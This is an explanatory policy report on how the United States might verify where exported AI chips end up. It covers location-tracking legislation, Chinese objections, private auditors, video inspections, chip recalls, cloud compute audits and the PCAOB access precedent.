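The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia representatives told him in private technical discussions that "of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

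The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own product support Foster's account, though Foster, as a cosponsor, has an interest in giving it. The association's claim that the technology is untested now seems stronger than its claim that it is infeasible. Software that helps customers manage their equipment differs meaningfully from a system that the government relies on to accuse someone of a crime.

The association also argues that rushing to require "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could damage global trust in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a June 2026 news report. Given the cost estimates, the claim that the features are costly is unconvincing, at least for location checks. The bill also allows audits at every buyer's site, which could be expensive.

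The security concern is more serious. Any new software that handles a chip's secret keys or accepts outside messages gives hackers something else to attack, and a flaw could affect every chip of the same model. The June text directs Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it considers stronger mechanisms, and doesn't direct it to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. A good design would also limit the software to signing a number and sending it back, which doesn't require access to a customer's data or the power to turn off the chip. Independent experts could check this if manufacturers published the code.

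Location tracking raises fewer privacy concerns for data centers than for phones, because a server's location doesn't reveal a person's movements. But a company may not want a competitor, a supplier or the US government to know how many chips it runs and in which city. Some countries also restrict what data can leave their territory. The June text would have Commerce explain how its rules apply in those countries and allow some flexibility. Commerce could also collect less information by asking only whether a chip is in an approved country, rather than for its exact position.

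The industry and the bill's sponsors predict opposite effects on sales. The industry fears that buyers will choose chips without American tracking. The sponsors argue in the bill as introduced (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) that better detection of smuggling could allow looser controls and larger shipments to more countries. The three location companies made a similar case for faster approvals and bigger contracts. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to increase license denials.

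These effects could all occur, in different places. A Malaysian data center that now needs a license might gladly accept location checks in exchange for faster BIS approval of its order. But the June text only calls for Commerce to recommend where it could relax controls, so buyers would face the checks with no guarantee of easier access. A buyer with a good non-American alternative would have little reason to accept the checks.

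### Beijing's suspicion of tracked chips

China began objecting before Nvidia had announced any tracking software. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. The agency pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents. It did not publish evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor.

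Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Its chief security officer argued that secret ways into a chip would help hackers, and distinguished them from optional software that the user controls. When Nvidia announced its location software that December, it said customers would install it themselves and that it would publish the code for the part that runs on their machines. This answers the charge of secret access fairly well, but the answer would be weaker if American law required the same software, because Chinese customers could no longer turn it off without breaking the terms on which they got the chips.

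Chinese suspicions also had some basis in American practice. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. These devices, a traditional tool of criminal investigators, were physically separate from Nvidia's chips. But that distinction might not have reassured Chinese buyers who had just heard Nvidia's denial.

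By July 2026, Congress was moving to add the three chip bills to the defense bill, and Beijing was calling the proposed curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

China's objection to location reporting is reasonable for chips that its companies buy lawfully. The United States would be just as unhappy if processors in American data centers reported to a server in Shanghai. The objection is much weaker for smuggled chips, because a buyer in Malaysia who agrees to location checks has no obligation to a Chinese customer who was never supposed to get the chips.

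If BIS required location checks for licensed H200s, Beijing could forbid Chinese companies to run the software. BIS would have to stop the sales or accept chips that don't report their location. Beijing already limits H200 imports and wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the threat of losing American ones may not persuade it to allow the software.

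## Proposals for private auditors, video inspection and chip recall

Avellar and Grunewald think the US government could put ten methods into practice within about a year. One measures how quickly a chip replies, and the other nine rely on documents, cameras, visits, couriers and customer records. BIS has too few people to do all this, so the plan gives much of the work to exporters, cloud companies and private auditors. Most of the plan targets smuggling through third countries such as Malaysia. The ratings and access levels in this table are Avellar and Grunewald's, while the last column is a judgment based on how China has treated inspectors so far.

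| Method | Who would do it | Rated effectiveness | Access needed | In mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Low | Not invasive | Only up to the buyer's own records |
| On-site inspection | Auditor or BIS | High | Invasive | Only with Chinese consent |
| Fixed cameras | Auditor or BIS | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup | Very unlikely |
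| Live video walkthrough | Auditor or BIS | Medium | Relatively invasive | Possible with consent |
| Return of randomly chosen chips | Owner, at BIS's request | High | Relatively invasive | Only with consent, and weak evidence |
| Stricter customer screening | Exporter or auditor | Medium | Not invasive | Yes, with gaps in the records |
| Audits of that screening | Auditor | Medium | Not invasive | Yes, at the American exporter |
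| Comparing declared use with line of business | Auditor | Low | Not invasive | Yes, with the same gaps |
| Audits of computing use | Cloud company, then auditor or BIS | Medium | Relatively invasive | Only if China lets the records out |

A method rated "high" is hard to evade even for a well-funded buyer with government links. A sophisticated buyer has some way around a "medium" method, and a moderately resourced smuggler working alone can defeat a "low" one. Avellar and Grunewald did not test these ratings, and the "high" rating for site visits seems too high after the Super Micro allegations. They note that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. They propose that companies name their representatives in advance, so that inspectors can check credentials at the door, and that inspectors confirm that the machines work.

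### Papers and customer checks

In document tracing, an auditor picks chips at random and uses licenses, export filings, air waybills and warehouse receipts to follow each one from the factory to the data center. Certification schemes already trace sustainable commodities this way. The method works best when an American company sells directly to the final user. Many chips pass through small resellers around the world, and the original exporter is generally liable for what a reseller does only if it knew of a planned diversion or ignored warning signs. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, an auditor would have followed legitimate-looking papers only as far as Company-1.

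Under stricter customer screening, an exporter would collect the names of the buyer's owners, directors and major shareholders before a high-risk sale, along with the address where the chips will run and a promise of no military use. Software would then search public records for links to blacklisted companies. Exporters now often collect little more than a name, an address and financial statements. An auditor could later confirm that the exporter had done the screening, and BIS could compare the screening files with shipping records to find unscreened customers.

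*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), went further for large orders. It suggested that exporters visit the buyer's site and require the buyer by contract to get any license it needs before reselling.

Screening customers is the most practical method for licensed sales in China because exporters can do it without anyone entering the country. However, China has cut foreign access to many company records, which makes screening less effective. Screening also ends when the goods ship, so it cannot show what a customer that passed does later.

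### Auditors that the importer hires

Avellar and Grunewald propose letting accredited private auditors make site visits in place of BIS officers. Under Grunewald's plan in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, BIS would accredit the firms, and importers of certain goods would have to hire one. The requirement could be a license condition, or BIS could exempt importers that use an auditor from needing a license. Each auditing firm would submit an audit plan for BIS's approval, and BIS could penalize a firm that failed to carry out its plan. Candidates include the big accounting firms and inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas.

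Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips, with more visits to larger sites, would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 a visit, and BIS would need six to 14 staff to supervise them. There would be 840 visits a year for each million chips, compared with the roughly 1,500 end-use checks BIS makes each year on all goods worldwide.

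The estimate appears to assume that a visit exposes every replica and missing chip. A more basic objection is that the company under inspection chooses and pays the inspector. At Grunewald's prices, Lakeside, the hypothetical cloud company with 1,000 chips, would pay an auditor about $2,500 a year, while the 12 servers it sold in the earlier example would be worth around $4 million. Lakeside could offer the auditor many times the normal fee to overlook the missing servers and still profit.

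Some evidence suggests that an auditor's employer affects how many violations the auditor records. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, compared four ways of supplying auditors to check working conditions at a global clothing brand's suppliers. The brand's in-house auditors recorded more violations. A clothing brand has some reason to want bad news about a supplier because it has a reputation to protect, but a chip importer has no such reason to want bad news about itself.

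In *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub*, Carlson and Huneke (2024) worry more about what auditors look at. They cite a chip company's audit official, who told Senate investigators that checks on distributors were "not difficult" and "scripted". An auditor who reviews documents supplied by a dishonest company will mostly confirm that company's story. They also argue that a small number of bad actors probably account for much of the diversion, so easy audits spread evenly over all distributors would hardly reduce it. Private auditors would also lack access to classified intelligence, which may be the only sign that a buyer is a front company.

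Grunewald's answer is to have BIS supervise the auditors. A large inspection firm that helped one client cheat would risk losing its accreditation, and with it the fees from all its other clients. This argument is convincing for a firm like SGS but less so for a new company with three customers. BIS could strengthen the system by assigning auditors itself, paying them from a common fund and repeating some of their visits. If BIS repeated 5 percent of visits, an auditor who falsely passed ten sites would have a 40 percent chance of a repeat visit to at least one of them. These repeats would total only about 42 visits a year for each million chips.

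The better argument for private auditors is that without them, there would often be no visit. Grunewald thinks BIS makes very few routine checks on AI chips. Even a mediocre auditor would notice an empty building, so a smuggler would have to pay for replicas or bribes to pass the inspection.

### Cameras and video calls

An auditor could also watch the servers remotely through fixed cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses cameras in tamper-evident housings to monitor nuclear material between visits. United Nations inspectors in Iraq also used remotely controlled cameras to monitor missile-engine test stands.

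Avellar and Grunewald propose placing each camera within view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on the other's recording. Each camera would hold a cryptographic certificate proving that the footage came from it, and the auditor would control the encrypted video stream. These precautions mainly guard against AI-generated video, which could show a full server hall that no longer exists.

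Cameras that run all year have a large advantage over a one-day visit. A camera at the loading dock could record servers leaving the week after an officer's visit. But even if a camera is secure and its footage is authentic, the servers it films could be replicas.

A live walkthrough needs only one camera and an employee to carry it. The auditor tells the employee where to go, asks them to open certain racks and read out serial numbers, and makes unexpected requests, such as to hold up a code. The auditor should also ask the employee to switch on a chip and have it sign a random number. Without such tests, a video call may be no better as evidence than the pictures that Sun allegedly sent to Super Micro's absent auditor.

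A permanent American-controlled camera in a Tencent data center in mainland China seems out of the question. A video call is less intrusive and needs no travel, so MOFCOM could approve one within a day if it wanted to. BIS could ask for calls in the months between visits, when it now sees nothing. A one-hour call at a day's notice might be more useful than a full visit after a 100-day wait.

### Calling chips in

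Under the most unusual proposal, owners would send chips in for inspection instead of inspectors visiting them. BIS would keep a registry of who owns each chip and draw serial numbers at random. The owners would have 24 to 48 hours to ship the selected chips to an American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check each chip's identity, look for tampering and send it back. BIS would investigate if a chip arrived late or not at all.

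*How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) proposed random checks on registered chips, and a few months later CNAS worked out a version in which the chips are mailed in. In CNAS's example, smugglers have taken 10,000 chips from a pool of a million. BIS would need to recall 229 chips to have a 90 percent chance of selecting at least one missing chip. Doing this every six months would mean recalling about 460 chips a year.

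How much of a burden this is depends on the size of the pool. Avellar and Grunewald compare recalls with ordinary maintenance, using the supercomputing center that replaced about 0.45 percent of its chips a year. The table shows a single round of recalls with a 95 percent chance of requesting at least one missing chip:

| Chips in the pool | Missing chips | Chips to recall | Replaced anyway each year at 0.45% |
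|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | about 300 | 4,500 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | about 150 | 450 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 29 | 4 or 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 260 | 4 or 5 |

Recalls add little to normal maintenance when a large pool of chips is spread over many owners, but they would seriously disrupt a single buyer like Lakeside. Recalling 29 chips would interrupt more than 20 of its 125 servers at once, and detecting a 1 percent shortfall would require shipping a quarter of its chips. BIS would do better to visit a company of that size.

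CNAS expected an even lighter burden because it assumed that data centers replace about 5 percent of their chips a year. Its most optimistic assumption about reliability was 0.67 percent, still above the rate the center recorded. However, a busy commercial data center may wear out its chips faster. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) found that the same center's newly installed H100s averaged only about 20 percent utilization.

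Cui and colleagues also write that staff must reset a whole server to service one chip, and that letting current jobs finish, doing the maintenance and restarting can take up to 48 hours. An owner with a 24-hour deadline might therefore have to interrupt a customer's job. If an eight-chip server stood idle for a full week, at about $2.50 per chip per hour, the owner would lose roughly $3,400. With 300 recalls a year among 100,000 chips, the losses would total about $1 million, compared with more than $2 billion in potential rental income. Both proposals suggest providing replacement chips from a BIS reserve, which would reduce the loss.

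The government's costs are less certain. In July 2023, Schneider and colleagues estimated that 5,000 inspections a year would cost less than $5 million. That October, CNAS estimated $11.8 million for the same number of inspections, mostly for staff at 30 offices. CNAS's program could handle 30,000 inspections, which would raise the total to nearly $17 million at its estimate of $200 each.

Recalls also depend on a registry that BIS does not have. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) revisits the problem. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025) describes a proposal for companies to tell BIS within a month about foreign transactions that change the ownership or location of more than 100 chips. The threshold spares small customers paperwork, but a transfer of Lakeside's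 12 missing servers, which hold 96 chips, would fall below it. The registry would also need prompt reports of broken chips, or an owner could answer a recall by saying that the chip had failed and been scrapped.

Avellar and Grunewald rate recall as highly effective because a chip in China should not be able to reach an embassy in Malaysia in time. That may be too optimistic, since someone could carry a chip in hand luggage on a four-hour flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur and give it to a courier there. In the example of 100,000 chips, BIS would ask for only about three of the missing ones, so the smuggler would need to retrieve only those. Persuading the Chinese customer to remove them from a working system would be harder. Recall would catch a broker who had sold the chips and lost touch with the buyer, but it might miss a company using its own chips in China.

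A recall would prove much less inside China. If Tencent had lent a chip to a nearby military institute, it could collect the chip the same day and still meet the deadline. Chinese regulators already suspect American chips of containing backdoors, and they would be unlikely to want a chip back in a data center after it had spent two days in the US embassy.

### Whom a data center serves

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access through the cloud "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers. Avellar and Grunewald's answer is an audit of computing use, in which a cloud company reports twice a year how much computing each large customer received. An auditor or BIS checks the figures against billing records and server logs. The basic calculation is:

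computing used = peak speed × share of peak used × time × number of chips

This gives a total over a period, but the threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access is based on how much capacity a Chinese customer has at one time. A customer that rents 1,000 H200s for one month receives as much computing as one that rents 100 for ten months, yet only the first exceeds the threshold of about 760 chips. Auditors would therefore need to report both the total and the largest number of chips each customer had at one time.

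Auditors would also have to find out who actually uses each account. If the Chinese army took 1 percent of Lakeside's capacity, it would use about 22,000 chip-hours a quarter. If auditors examined only customers above 10,000 chip-hours, the army could avoid review by splitting the work among five contractors that use 4,400 each. It could also spread the work over several cloud companies, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share warning signs with each other, as banks do to detect fraud.

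Under this proposal, auditors would also compare customers' declared uses with their ordinary business. Very heavy computing by a small biology laboratory, for example, would justify questions. But a front company can choose a line of business that explains its computing bills, and heavy use by an AI company would not surprise anyone.

These audits suit Malaysia, where a data center that wants more chips has reason to show auditors its records. In China, they would cover the evidence BIS lacks about licensed H200s, but the cloud company would have to give records of its Chinese customers to an American agency or a firm working for one.

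### The sites nobody declares

In the 1980s Iraq allowed the IAEA to inspect its declared nuclear facilities while running a secret weapons program that the inspectors did not detect. The program's extent became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the failure partly to the agency's heavy reliance on routine inspections of particular facilities. Inspectors could account correctly for the material they were shown and still miss the weapons program.

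The IAEA has since moved toward assessing all its information about a state's nuclear activities together. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the agency uses for this. Many measure nuclear material and have no equivalent for chips, but both nuclear and chip inspectors can use public records and other outside information.

BIS faces the same problem when it visits licensed buyers. Lakeside's declared data center could pass every inspection while a second hall full of smuggled chips ran somewhere else. Epoch AI, a research group, has added up allegations of diverted or missing chips, and the total by the end of 2025 is equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s. That would be about a quarter as much computing power as China is estimated to have imported legally or produced itself, although courts have not tested most of the allegations.

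BIS has one advantage over nuclear inspectors, because a few companies design nearly all the controlled chips and each chip can be identified individually from the day it is made. With a complete registry, a chip smuggled into an undeclared data center in China would be missing from a declared site elsewhere, where BIS might be able to check for it. BIS could also pay for tips, which can reveal sites that inspectors would not have known to visit. Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, proposes a rewards program modeled on the one for securities fraud.

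### Private inspectors in China

The best reason to try private auditors in China is that they might not be bound by the 2004 understanding, whose reported terms govern visits by US officials. Nvidia's contract with Tencent could in principle let an inspection company visit at a day's notice for as long as the chips were running. The 180-day limit would not apply, and MOFCOM would not have to schedule the visits.

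But Beijing would probably insist on arranging and watching these visits too, as it did with audits of validated end-users. It could use the Data Security Law of 2021, which forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. That ban could easily cover a serial number list or customer log sent to BIS. Carlson and Huneke also cite China's 2021 law against foreign sanctions and its 2024 rules on dual-use exports as obstacles to Chinese citizens who help with foreign compliance work, even outside China.

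A private auditor's local employees could go to prison if China considered them spies, whereas an American diplomat can expect expulsion. After the authorities detained five Mintz Group employees in 2023, few firms would send staff to ask who was using a Chinese data center unless MOFCOM had approved the visit. The large accounting and inspection firms also have business in China to protect, so they would have reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

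In a 2021 advisory, the Commerce Department and other US agencies warned that private audits may not be a credible source of information about forced labor in Xinjiang. Carlson and Huneke think Commerce could come to view export control audits the same way. It would then be awkward for BIS to accept a private report that Tencent was keeping its promises.

### What the accounting dispute settled

American regulators have already fought with China over access to private auditors' work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Chinese authorities refused to let it inspect such firms in China for more than a decade, according to Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022).

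In 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove Chinese companies from American exchanges if the PCAOB remained shut out for three years. Prentice, Xie and Heavey (2022) reported in *Chinese firms avert delisting as U.S. audit watchdog gets full inspection access* that about 200 companies, including Alibaba, were at risk. The two governments reached a deal in 2022, and that December the PCAOB announced that it had complete access for the first time. In its *FACT SHEET* (2022), the PCAOB credits the law with giving it leverage.

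The agreement was still working in October 2026, when the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). By then, Washington was scrutinizing the arrangement more closely. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side said it would not lower its standards in China and that cooperation depended on continued full access.

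This is good evidence that Beijing can let American inspectors see sensitive records, and keep doing so for years, when Chinese companies would otherwise lose something valuable. BIS's 60-day policy worked in a similar way in the same year. The threat in the 2020 law was stronger than BIS can usually make, because the deadline was in a statute and applied to every listed Chinese company at once. BIS decides case by case whether to blacklist a company, and a trade truce can alter that decision.

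It would also be harder to reach an agreement on inspecting chips than on inspecting accounts. Beijing wanted its companies to keep raising money in New York, but it limits their purchases of H200s and wants them to buy Chinese chips. A data center's logs could reveal what the Chinese government and army are working on, while an accounting file mostly concerns a company's own finances.

The dispute also shows why BIS would still need official access even with private auditors. To trust an auditor in Shanghai, BIS would sometimes have to check the auditor's files and repeat its visits, which would require the kind of permission the PCAOB spent more than a decade trying to get.

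Beijing might accept more inspections if the United States accepted them too. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a possible agreement between states in which data centers would contain verification hardware, and a jointly verified facility would check the results without exposing private data. China would learn about American computing in return for opening its own, whereas under an export license it receives only the chips.
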